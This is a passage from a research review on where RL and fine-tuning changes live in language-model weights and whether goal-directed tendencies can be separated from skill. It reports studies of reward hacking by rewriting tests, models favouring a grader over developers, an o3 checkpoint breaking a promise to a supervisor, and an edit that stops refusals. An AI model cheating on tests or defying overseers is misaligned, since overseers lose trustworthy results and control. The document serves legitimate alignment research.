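On average across the insertion and removal tests in Apertus, SFT's changes to the first 8 layers lowered d′ by 0.78, while its changes to the other 24 raised it by 0.31. The later layers seem to have made up for part of the loss. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50. Inserting the first 6 SFT layers into the pretrained model produced the full drop, and restoring the first 16 layers of the SFT model to their pretrained weights undid it. In tests with finer steps, the effect built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

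Both Apertus hybrids fall outside the range of the two original models, which calls for some caution. Stitching did not damage the models in general, since no hybrid was more than 0.08 outside that range on a control task about the truth of factual statements. But the models did that task well, while their authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. The result also held only partly on short chat messages. Restoring the first 8 layers of Apertus still undid the effect of SFT, but producing the effect in the pretrained model required inserting the first 16 SFT layers, not just the first 8.

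Laubrock also cautions that layers can carry a difference into another network without computing it. The early layers may write a slightly different signal into the residual stream that affects the judgment only when a much later layer uses it. A swap would then make the early layers appear responsible for the whole effect, even if the later layer does most of the computation that turns the difference into an answer.

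The depth also depended on the behavior. The pretrained Apertus model often got the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" backwards, with a d′ of −0.87. SFT raised d′ to 4.15, the highest possible score on the test. Restoring the first 8 layers preserved this improvement, restoring 12 cut d′ to 1.33, and restoring 16 removed the improvement completely. In OLMo 2, restoring 8 layers also preserved the improvement, while restoring 16 removed it.

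In Apertus, one round of SFT made one judgment worse, mainly through changes to layers 1 to 8, and another better, mainly through changes to layers 9 to 16. Restoring the first 8 layers undid the harm and kept the benefit, whereas uniform interpolation can't target one effect in this way. This is the clearest case so far of a layer swap separating two effects of the same training, but the two judgments are largely unrelated and may be easier to separate than a skill and the persistence that helps an agent use it.

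These swaps compare pretrained models with SFT models, so they can't show where RL stores behavior. In OLMo 2, the later RL stage barely changed the authorship judgments. On the textbook summaries, d′ was −0.46 before RL and −0.44 after.

### Swapping weights and patching activations

Activation patching also replaces part of a model's computation, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter runs the model on one input, saves some of its internal vectors (activations), and inserts them while the model processes another input. If the answer changes, the inserted vectors contained information that helps determine it. This shows where information is at a given point in the computation, whereas a weight swap identifies the weight changes from training that a behavior depends on.

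*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* shows how far the places where RL changes a model can be from the places that carry its behavior. A 28-layer Qwen2.5 model learned tic-tac-toe through GRPO, and the share of positions in which it chose the best move rose from 8% to about 76%. The model's internal vectors changed most around layer 12, where a statistic for how clearly they separated early, middle and late stages of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. Simple classifiers could already identify the stage perfectly from a middle layer before RL, so the training made existing information more prominent.

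For the patching test, the researchers built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board had a single best move, and the two best moves were different. Without patching, the trained model played the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 cases. When the researchers inserted the other board's vector at the answer position after layer 25, the count rose to 66. A vector from an unrelated board made the model play that board's move in only 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

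The test ran both boards through the same trained model, so it did not compare weights from before and after RL. It also replaced the vector at only one position in the text, and information about the board may not reach that position until the late layers. The result therefore does not show that the changes at layer 12 are unimportant or that RL put the skill in the late layers.

Suppose RL changes only layer 2 of a small network. That layer computes the best move at the tokens describing the board, and layer 3 copies the result to the answer position. Patching the answer position has no effect after layer 2 and a complete effect after layer 3. Restoring layer 3's old weights does nothing because they never changed, but restoring layer 2's removes the skill. Patching therefore correctly identifies layer 3, and restoring weights correctly identifies layer 2.

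Laubrock observed something similar in a real model by inserting activations from the SFT version of OLMo 2 into the pretrained version as both processed the same text. For negated statements, inserting the activations at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12 but none from layer 20 onward. By layer 16, inserting those at all the tokens after the statement transferred 97%. The final token's activations alone transferred most of the repair only from layer 20, where they transferred 89%. Testing only the final token would therefore have suggested layer 20 or later, above the layers whose weights carried the repair (9 to 16).

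The two methods give exactly the same result when the exchanged layers are the first ones in the network. For example, taking the first 8 layers from another checkpoint is equivalent to running that checkpoint on the same text and copying its layer 8 output vectors into the original model at every position. Exchanging a block in the middle of the network has no such equivalent, because the new layers receive input from the original model's earlier layers.

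Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the original Qwen model and found that mathematical reasoning depended most on the late layers. Yet those layers accounted for little of RL's gains in two of the three recipes, so a layer can be essential to a skill even if RL hardly improved what it does.

Restoring the tic-tac-toe model's middle or late layers to their weights from before RL would show which changes its play depends on, but this simple experiment has not been done.

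### How far the middle-layer pattern extends

Since the models differ in depth, the results are easier to compare as positions between the first layer (0%) and the last (100%):

| Change | Training | Layers with a large effect | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programs or wrong answers | RL | 24–31 of 64 | 38–50% |
| Vision-to-reasoning alignment, two of three recipes | RL | middle third of 28 | 36–68% |
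| Truth of negated statements, Apertus and OLMo 2 | SFT | 9–16 of 32 | 25–50% |
| Authorship of textbook summaries, Apertus | SFT | 3–8 of 32 | 6–25% |

The first three ranges overlap between 38% and 50% of the way through the network. The overlap is suggestive, but it is based on four original models and on blocks whose boundaries the experimenters chose in advance. It is also not specific to RL, since SFT repaired the judgment of negated statements in the same region, and restricted training works best in the middle with either SFT or RL.

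In these studies, the middle layers carried one RL-trained programming habit and probably part of the gain in two vision-language recipes, while results from a third recipe pointed to the early layers. The middle is therefore a sensible first place to test a new behavior, but the experimenter also needs to swap the early and late layers of the same model, because two behaviors from the same training run can depend on layers at different depths.

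## Which modules and directions within a layer carry them?

Swapping a whole layer exchanges all of its matrices at once, so it can't show whether a behavior depends on the layer's attention, its feed-forward part or only a few directions within either. Finer swaps exchange one type of module throughout the network, or only some of the singular directions within each matrix. In one of these experiments, a single direction per matrix reproduced nearly all of RL's gain in mathematics.

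### Swapping one type of module

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that reasoning depends mainly on the attention output projection, the matrix that writes the heads' results into the residual stream. They replaced one type of module in every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its counterpart from a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on the Qwen model. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning on text from its larger model R1, so the experiment tests weight changes from imitation rather than RL.

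| Modules taken from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 problems solved, of 30 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | 15,532 |
| All | 7 | 11,892 |

Swapping in the output projection alone recovered four of the five extra problems, which is surprising for a hybrid with no further training. But the gain is small, and it disappeared in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the same swap made answers longer without solving noticeably more problems. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch in the normalization weights, but swapping those as well did not help.

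The zeros in the table are weak evidence that the other modules don't matter. The feed-forward hybrid wrote repetitive nonsense, which suggests general damage. Matrices can also depend on each other. If fine-tuning flipped the sign of both the value and the output matrix, attention's output would be unchanged, but a hybrid with one matrix from each model would produce the negative of that output. Large SFT updates make such mismatches more likely than small RL updates do.

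In another test, Shao and Wu set one type of module to zero in 26 blocks of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model could still hold a conversation without the output projections in those blocks, which they take as a sign that these matrices serve reasoning instead. But it could also do so without the value matrices. Attention's entire contribution to a block passes through both matrices, so setting either to zero removes all of it, and the test can't be used to distinguish their roles.

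They also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions while freezing most of its weights. Training only the output projections, embeddings, unembedding and normalization weights gave 89.0% on MATH500, compared with 90.6% for full training. When the output projections were frozen too, the score was 75.6%. On graduate-level science questions, the gap between partial and full training was wider, at 52.0% against 59.1%. None of the runs trained another type of module in place of the output projections, so the experiment does not show that output projections are better suited to reasoning than, say, value matrices.

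The only module swap on an actual RL update, in the thinking-leakage experiment, gave a different result. The matrices that read from the residual stream carried more of the gain than those that write to it, which include the output projections.

### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared checkpoints from just before and just after RL. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the hint raised the probability of the wrong option. They counted only questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without the hint, so the measure reflects a tendency to follow hints more than a lack of knowledge. RL with verifiable rewards increased the hints' effect in 12 of 13 comparisons, by about 1 to 12 percentage points.

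To find out where this change acts, the team ran the same prompt through both checkpoints, recorded the attention patterns (the strengths A_ij) of one, the donor, and made the other use them in six middle layers. They left all the weights unchanged. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved the effect by 61% to 73% of the difference between the two checkpoints in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whichever checkpoint was the donor.

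The first controls did not support the claim that the middle layers are special. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the claim required these layers to move the effect more than twice as much as any control set. In Tulu, two random sets of layers moved it by 0.63 to 0.74, about as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the head that contributes most to turning the hint into an answer.

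The team then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, leaving out layer 17, the middle layers and the layers whose heads look at the hinted letter. All of them moved the effect by less than 0.3, which rules out the possibility that any six layers would do. But the middle layers aren't unique, because in Tulu layer 17 alone moved the effect by 0.64 to 0.68, nearly as much as all six middle layers. Layer 17 and the middle layers together moved it by 0.88 to 0.89, far less than the sum of their separate effects. This overlap is expected because the donor's pattern in layer 17 already reflects what its layers 10 to 15 have done. The team discovered the role of layer 17 on the same questions it used to test the new random sets, so a test on new questions would be more convincing.

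Swapping attention patterns doesn't show which weights are responsible, because a pattern depends on the layer's input as well as its weights. Exchanging only the queries moved the effect by 0.46 to 0.57, the largest share of any single component, but a query can change because its matrix changed or because its input did.

Weight-copying experiments suggest that the heads' input can matter more than their own weights, at least after SFT. When the team copied the pretrained query and output weights of six important heads into Tulu's SFT model, the share of hinted questions on which it gave the hinted answer only rose from 80% to 81–82%. Copying just the feed-forward matrices of the first two layers from the SFT model into the pretrained one raised that share from 21% to 57%. Some of this increase probably came from learning the chat format, because correct answers without a hint also rose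 from 3% to 22%. These results suggest that the heads may be responding to changes made elsewhere, as does the thinking-leakage study, which traced a change to a few attention heads but didn't find it in their weights. Swapping the weights of the six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after RL would test this directly.

### Breaking a matrix into directions

A module can also be divided by direction, using singular value decomposition. Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

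| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Stronger direction | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Weaker direction | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The stronger part turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and ignores the input (1, −1). The weaker part turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and ignores (1, 1). Each part therefore recognizes one input pattern and writes one output pattern, and its singular value (4 or 2 here) is the factor by which it stretches the input. For any update Δ to a matrix, the decomposition is

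Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where v is the input pattern, u is the output pattern and σ is the strength.

The rank is the number of parts with a strength above zero, which is 2 in the example. The squared strengths add up to the sum of the squared entries: 4² + 2² = 20, and 3² + 1² + 1² + 3² = 20. The stronger part therefore accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of that sum.

### How one direction can be enough

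Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates have nearly full rank. Yet Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that adding only the strongest direction of each matrix's update to the base model made it reason about as well as the fully trained model. In their runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that direction held 19.3% of the update's norm, or only about 3.7% of its squared norm.

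These findings are compatible because they measure different things:

| Measure | What it counts | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Directions with any change at all | Over 99% of the maximum |
| Share of squared change | How much of the movement one direction holds | About 3.7% for the strongest |
| Behavior recovered | What the model can do with that direction alone | Nearly all of the trained model's score |

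Suppose RL adds one coordinated pattern of strength 1 to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, along with random changes whose total norm is 5. Rounding and noisy gradients would both produce such random changes. They give the update full rank, and the pattern accounts for just 1/26, or 3.8%, of the squared change. But the random changes are spread over thousands of directions, none stronger than about 0.16. When an input matches the pattern, the pattern shifts the output by 1, while the random changes shift it by only about 0.08. A small share of the total change can therefore produce most of the effect.

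In the recovery experiment, Cai and colleagues scaled the direction up until its norm equaled that of the whole update. The direction has 19.3% of the update's norm, so this meant multiplying it by about five. Performance peaked at about 0.7 of that length, or roughly 3.6 times the direction's strength in the trained model. The experiment therefore shows that going further along the direction improves reasoning, but not that the 3.7% produced the trained model's whole gain.

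Their main measure also makes weak results look better than they are, because it divides the new model's accuracy by the trained model's accuracy without first subtracting the base model's accuracy from both. On MATH500, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 62% after 5% of its RL training and 81% at the end, so even the early checkpoint would rate 77%. This hardly matters for the average across models, which is 99%. A test on a simplified poker game avoids the problem, because the model won just 3% of games early in training. It won 65% after full training and 62% with one direction per matrix.

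Cai and colleagues present the concentration in one direction as characteristic of RL, since it was much weaker or absent after other kinds of training. But the size of the update could explain the contrast:

| Training | Average norm of update | Share of norm in strongest direction | MATH500 accuracy relative to trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
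| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on fixed text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

The larger the update, the lower the score. Scaling one direction up to the full norm of an SFT update moves the weights about a thousand times as far as the same procedure does after RL. A relative score of 2.5% is also far below what the base model could probably achieve by itself, so this change seems to have broken the model. Comparing updates scaled to the same norm would show how much of the difference in scores is due to RL.

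A single direction can be enough without being necessary. Zhu, Liu and colleagues removed the eight strongest directions from each matrix's RL update, and the model kept about half of its gain. Cai and colleagues found that several weaker directions each improved reasoning when inserted separately. More than one direction therefore seems able to produce the useful change, just as either of two groups of weights was enough in the earlier example. Restoring only the strongest direction to its base value may leave much of a behavior in place.

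To find the modules that contribute most, they also measured how closely each module's strongest direction followed the model's accuracy during training. The fit was closest for feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers, and generally looser for attention matrices. Inserting the strongest directions from the third of modules with the closest fit worked better than inserting those from modules with a looser fit. This is further evidence against attributing the model's performance after RL mainly to the attention output projection.

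### When the first words make the difference

A small change in the weights can have a large effect if it changes how an answer begins. When Cai and colleagues had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens written by their one-direction model, the base model scored close to the fully trained model. In their sample geometry problem, the base model begins "To solve this problem", while the trained model and the one-direction model both begin "Alright, I have this geometry problem".

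In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by making the pretrained Olmo 3 7B begin every answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", without changing any weights. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the model that RL had produced from it. For the pretrained Qwen3 14B, beginning with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same as after RL. RL raised the probability of these openings from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and RL models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

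In the clearest test, one model generated the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other model continued from there.

| | Base model continues | RL model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model writes opening | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| RL model writes opening | 77.7% | 75.1% |

Switching to an RL-written opening added 36 points when the base model continued and 31 when the RL model did. Switching to the RL model for the continuation added 2 points after a base-written opening and subtracted 2.6 after an RL-written one. The Shapley value is therefore 33.7 points for the opening, slightly more than the whole gain from RL, and −0.3 for the continuation. The test may slightly understate what the RL model adds when it continues, because some base-written openings already contain a final answer and leave less to improve. But that can't explain why the base model did so well after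 an RL-written opening.

The preference for these openings is also visible in the weights. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo with a rank-64 adapter and decomposed its changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream. In the last layer's feed-forward "down" matrix, two directions held 55.9% of the squared change. Converted into next-token scores, these directions favored variants of "Okay" and paragraph breaks. Such concentration is easier to get with this adapter, which can change each matrix along at most 64 directions, than with full training.

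Most directions were nearly inactive at the moment the answer began. If f_i is the average squared output of direction i at that point, the effective number of active directions is

(Σ f_i)² / Σ f_i²

The effective number of active directions would be 64 if all were equally active and 1 if only one were. It averaged about 1.6 for both the feed-forward and the attention output matrices. The strongest directions favored the opening's tokens mainly in the second half of the network.

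The team then edited only the last layer's "down" matrix in the pretrained model to make it write the opening by itself. They moved the matrix in the direction GC⁻¹, where G is the gradient that raises the opening's probability and C describes the inputs the matrix receives on ordinary text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps the edit's effect small on common inputs. The edited models were nearly as accurate as models given the opening, and Olmo's ability to predict ordinary web text hardly changed. This shows that a change to one matrix can look like a large gain in reasoning skill when it only triggers a skill the model already has. Like other optimized edits, it doesn't show where in the weights the gain from RL lies.

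The trigger came from earlier training. After "okay" was replaced with "chicken" throughout the text used in one training stage, the model scored 37.2% on MATH500 when its answers started with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% without the replacement. Openings can trigger other behaviors too. When Olmo began with "Okay," and no blank line, 42.4% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 0.2% when the period and blank line came first.

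These results come mostly from models that went straight from pretraining to RL. None of the openings tested helped Llama 3.1 8B, and the fully post-trained Olmo 3 Think scored 96% with or without the opening. Where the effect occurs, it can mislead anyone who swaps modules or directions and then scores only the final answers. Giving every mixed model the same opening would help, because any remaining difference would have to arise later in the answer.

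### Mixing two models direction by direction

Partial interpolation can use a different α for each direction instead of each layer. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S³*, did this with pairs of released Qwen3 models, an Instruct model that answers fairly briefly and a Thinking model that reasons at length. Both models in a pair had been through post-training, so the difference between them is not a base-to-RL update. The method, Spectral Null-Space Swap, starts from an Instruct matrix W₀ and adds only part of the difference Δ:

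W = W₀ + Δ − P(Δ), where P(Δ) = U_k U_kᵀ Δ V_k V_kᵀ

U_k and V_k contain the k strongest output and input directions of the original matrix W₀. P(Δ) is the part of the difference Δ that maps the strong input directions to the strong output directions. The method sets α to 0 for that part and to 1 for the rest, so it keeps the Instruct model's mapping between these directions and takes everything else from the Thinking model.

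Suppose W₀ is the two-by-two matrix above and k is 1. The method discards a difference that adds 0.5 to all four entries, because that difference lies entirely in the protected direction. It keeps one that adds 0.5 to the two 3s and subtracts 0.5 from the two 1s, which lies entirely outside the protected direction.

Ma and colleagues protected every direction of W₀ in a 4-billion-parameter model and added the two parts of the difference separately to see what each does. They averaged the scores over five mathematics competitions.

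| Part of the difference added | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 54.1% | 8,280 |
| Inside the Instruct model's directions | 58.6% | 8,891 |
| Outside them | 70.2% | 15,071 |
| All (Thinking) | 70.3% | 20,269 |

The outside part recovered 99% of the gain in accuracy but only 57% of the extra length. This is an encouraging example of weakening the habit of writing at length while keeping the skill that came with it. The result also fits the idea that useful changes tend to avoid a matrix's principal directions, although RL can succeed when an adapter confines the changes to those directions.

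Uniform interpolation can shorten answers too. Averaging the published scores on four text-only mathematics tests gives the following comparison, in which S³ protects the strongest 80% of directions:

| Model | Thinking | Uniform, α = 0.8 | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, accuracy | 65.1% | 68.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, tokens | 21,000 | 17,800 | 15,600 |
| Qwen3 30B, accuracy | 75.7% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
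| Qwen3 30B, tokens | 18,300 | 16,400 | 13,500 |

S³ saved more tokens than the uniform mixture at similar accuracy, but a uniform mixture with a lower α might have saved just as many. A fair comparison would use the uniform α that gives the same answer length.

The split also depends on the shape of the matrix. If a square matrix has full rank, its directions cover every possible change, so protecting all of them would discard the whole difference. In a matrix with 1,024 rows and 2,560 columns, the protected part would contain 40% of a random change. Some of the apparent difference in function between the two parts could therefore come from the dimensions of the matrices.

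*Spectral Rewiring* (2026) decomposes an RL update and keeps the part aligned with the base model's directions, according to Ma and colleagues' description of this line of work. S³ would mostly discard that part. To test whether it matters which directions are kept, a developer could apply both methods to the same RL update and also try removing random sets of directions of the same size.

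## Have goal-directed tendencies been separated from skill in the weights?

No one has yet separated goal-directed tendencies from skill in the weights, at least not in a model that went through ordinary RL. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied α by layer or module between a base model and its RL-trained agent and then measured agentic dispositions such as persistence. The closest experiments each did only part of this. Zheng and colleagues traced a habit of exploiting loose tests by writing slow programs to the middle layers, but that habit is narrow, and both of their models had been through RL. Zhang and colleagues trained single layers on agentic tasks, but measured only the agents' performance, not their dispositions.

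### Choosing in advance where cheating goes

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, separated cheating from skill, but only by deciding before training where each should go. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and adds two sets of neurons to the feed-forward part of every layer, one to keep and one to discard. A monitoring program checks each answer for cheating. If it finds any, training updates only the neurons to discard; otherwise, it updates both sets. After training, the developer deletes the discard set.

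In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return a solution and the code that tested it, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the test. The monitor could detect only one of the three ways of doing this.

| Training | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|
| RL with a penalty for detected cheating | about 26%, all by an undetected method |
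| Both sets learn from every answer, then one is deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | almost none |

After deletion, the GRAFT model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the task that made cheating impossible.

The second row is the most informative about ordinary RL, because nothing in that run steered cheating towards either set of neurons. The remaining set kept as much skill as GRAFT's did, but also a good deal of the cheating. But the two sets were identical in size and position, so this result doesn't rule out a natural division of skill and cheating between layers, or between attention and feed-forward weights.

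Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT on agentic coding, using supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model. When a prompt told the model to subvert the task, the GRAFT version cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and 80% for a version trained without the routing. Without that prompt, most methods held the cheating rate below about 5%, so it was hard to distinguish them. With GRAFT, useful skills can also end up in the neurons that the developer deletes, and it often did worse on the intended task than simpler methods such as penalties.

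Weaker evidence suggests that skill and cheating use different directions. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. They compared the strongest direction of each matrix's update at steps 20 and 80. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and was roughly 0.2 lower in a run that learned to use the loophole. They then allowed RL to change each matrix's output only along one, five or ten directions taken from a short round of clean supervised training. After two passes through the data, the restricted models scored between 0.51 and 0.53 without the loophole, while the ordinary RL model had fallen to zero.

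That result is consistent with goal-directed tendencies and skill lying in separate directions in the weights, but the restriction only delayed the cheating. Restricting training to any few directions might also slow the discovery of a loophole, and the main comparison did not test random directions.

### How much of its ability does a model use?

An experimenter looking for agentic dispositions in a mixed model needs measures that do not simply track skill. The goal-directedness score from Everitt and colleagues is the share of a model's ability that it uses, so it depends on a good estimate of that ability. For the tower-building task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They took the resulting tower as the best the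 model could have built.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and on most of a separate test of persistence, in which a half-built tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable about a model.

The ability estimate has to be redone for each mixed model. Suppose there are five blocks, with heights drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. On average, a tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm tall, and a tower of the tallest two is 17.5 cm.

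| Model | Could build | Builds | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | 17.0 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.75 |
| After restoring some weights | 16.6 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.75 |

Restoring the weights made this imaginary agent worse at measuring but did not change its goal-directedness. An experimenter who reused the old estimate of 17.0 cm would get a score of 0.60 and wrongly conclude that the agent had become less goal-directed.

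The team also excluded runs that didn't finish within about 100 steps, which was reasonable for working models but would hide damage in a mixed model that repeats the same action forever. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would miss an agent that pursues something nobody asked for. The team left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the setup needs changes before it can test the agents of 2026.

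### Whose preferences does a model follow?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests a more specific disposition. The team fine-tunes two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents report that the automatic grader wants a certain behavior and that the developer's leadership wants the opposite. For the other copy, the two preferences are swapped. If p₁ is how often the first copy shows the behavior and p₂ how often the second does, then

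reward-seeking gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behavior.

In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. Højmark and colleagues gave this task to two checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of attempts when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and in 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. On coding-style questions involving two parties, the gap grew when one of them was the grader but changed little when neither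 was. Reward-seeking thus appears to have increased during this run, but this is only one run and most of the tasks were short.

The method also measures a larger effect after deliberate training. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss model to 86 in a version that had learned to cheat by editing test files. In a Kimi model trained in a similar way, it rose from 2 points to 15.

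Applying this measure to mixed models requires fine-tuning each one further, which changes the weights under study. A model that absorbs or recalls the documents poorly will also show a small gap, however reward-seeking it is. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result in a new model is hard to interpret. Pairs without the grader, such as users against the developer, would help as a control. If restoring some weights shrinks the grader's influence but not the gaps for these control pairs, reduced reward-seeking is a reasonable explanation. If all the gaps shrink, the model has probably just stopped using the documents.

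### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a simpler measure that needs no extra training. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. With the tests corrected, the same tasks measure honest skill. After RL that rewarded cheating, two models cheated on 52% and 13% of the short programming tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after standard coding RL. Rewarding cheating also improved honest performance on the short tasks but lowered it on larger software repairs, so skill did not always rise with cheating.

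This is probably the best first measure for a mixed model, because both scores come from the same problems. But it covers only one kind of misconduct, so it would miss an agent that never touches the tests but ignores requests to stop.

### Can an agent be less persistent and just as successful?

The main argument against separability is that persistence may be part of the skill. If an intervention lowers an agent's goal-directedness score without changing its skills, the agent always does worse at the task, wherever the responsible weights are. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the agent loses a third of its advantage over random behavior.

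A toy example shows the same problem for persistence. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and after each failure it tries again with probability p. Its overall success rate is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7p), and on an impossible task it makes 1 / (1 − p) attempts on average.

| Chance of trying again | Success on possible tasks | Attempts at an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
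| 50% | 46% | 2 |
| 90% | 81% | 10 |

If one general tendency to continue controls the behaviors in both columns, then reducing it makes the agent fail more often. But an agent could try again 90% of the time when it is free to do so and stop at once when someone refuses permission. Whether goal-directed tendencies can be separated from skill depends on whether RL taught one general tendency or several that respond to circumstances. A realistic intervention would therefore target persistence after being told to stop, unrequested actions, or serving the grader against the user's wishes, rather than goal-directedness as a whole.

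The layer-swapping results support separability. Half of the layers had almost no influence on the programming habit, and in Laubrock's experiment, restoring eight layers undid a harmful effect of SFT and kept a useful one. Comparisons between models also show a difference between having a skill and using it in a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. Each of these results shows that separation is possible in some form, but none involves a skill and a tendency that RL rewarded together over thousands of agentic episodes, which is the case where they are most likely to share weights.

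### Did RL add the tendency or make it more common?

Restoring weights can at best undo what RL did, so it matters whether RL created a tendency or made an existing one more frequent. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied the parallel question for skill. They gave an agent k attempts at each question, with at most T rounds of searching per attempt, and asked whether at least one attempt succeeded. If c of n recorded attempts are correct, the estimate is

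PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A large gain at k = 1 that disappears at high k would mean that RL had made existing solutions more frequent. Earlier work on mathematics had found that pattern. A gain that remains at high k suggests a new ability.

Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 200 questions. They then tested the base model and the resulting RL agent on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3% and the RL agent 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the RL agent scored 81%, the base model 77%, and an SFT model trained on the same 200 questions 73%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do by shifting probability towards strategies the base model already had.

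The evidence for expansion is weak. With 64 attempts per question, the RL agent solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the RL agent didn't. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds once in 200 tries on average would fail all 64 attempts 73% of the time.

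The evidence that RL shifted the model among strategies it already had is mixed. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the search queries in the RL agent's successful attempts, and less to the reasoning around them. But 84% of the RL agent's query sequences never appeared among the base model's attempts at the same question. That figure is hard to interpret because the base model seldom repeated itself either, producing about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts. The RL agent also did no better on a single attempt, so this run is a poor example of RL making good strategies more frequent.

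The metric is useful for studying dispositions. An experimenter can count episodes in which the agent deletes a test, for example, instead of episodes in which it succeeds. If restoring some weights lowers the deletion rate from 50% to 5%, the agent still has a 96% chance of deleting a test at least once in 64 independent episodes. If the base model also deletes tests occasionally, RL only made an existing behavior more frequent.

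A model can also have a good understanding of how to cheat but rarely do it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could work out what a flawed evaluator would accept. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions (0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3), although their safety training could partly keep them from acting on what they worked out.

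### Does the tendency come back?

Work on other kinds of interventions suggests that a suppressed behavior often returns, and that it need not return through the same weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests. The edit removed one direction, d, from the matrices that write to the residual stream:

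W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

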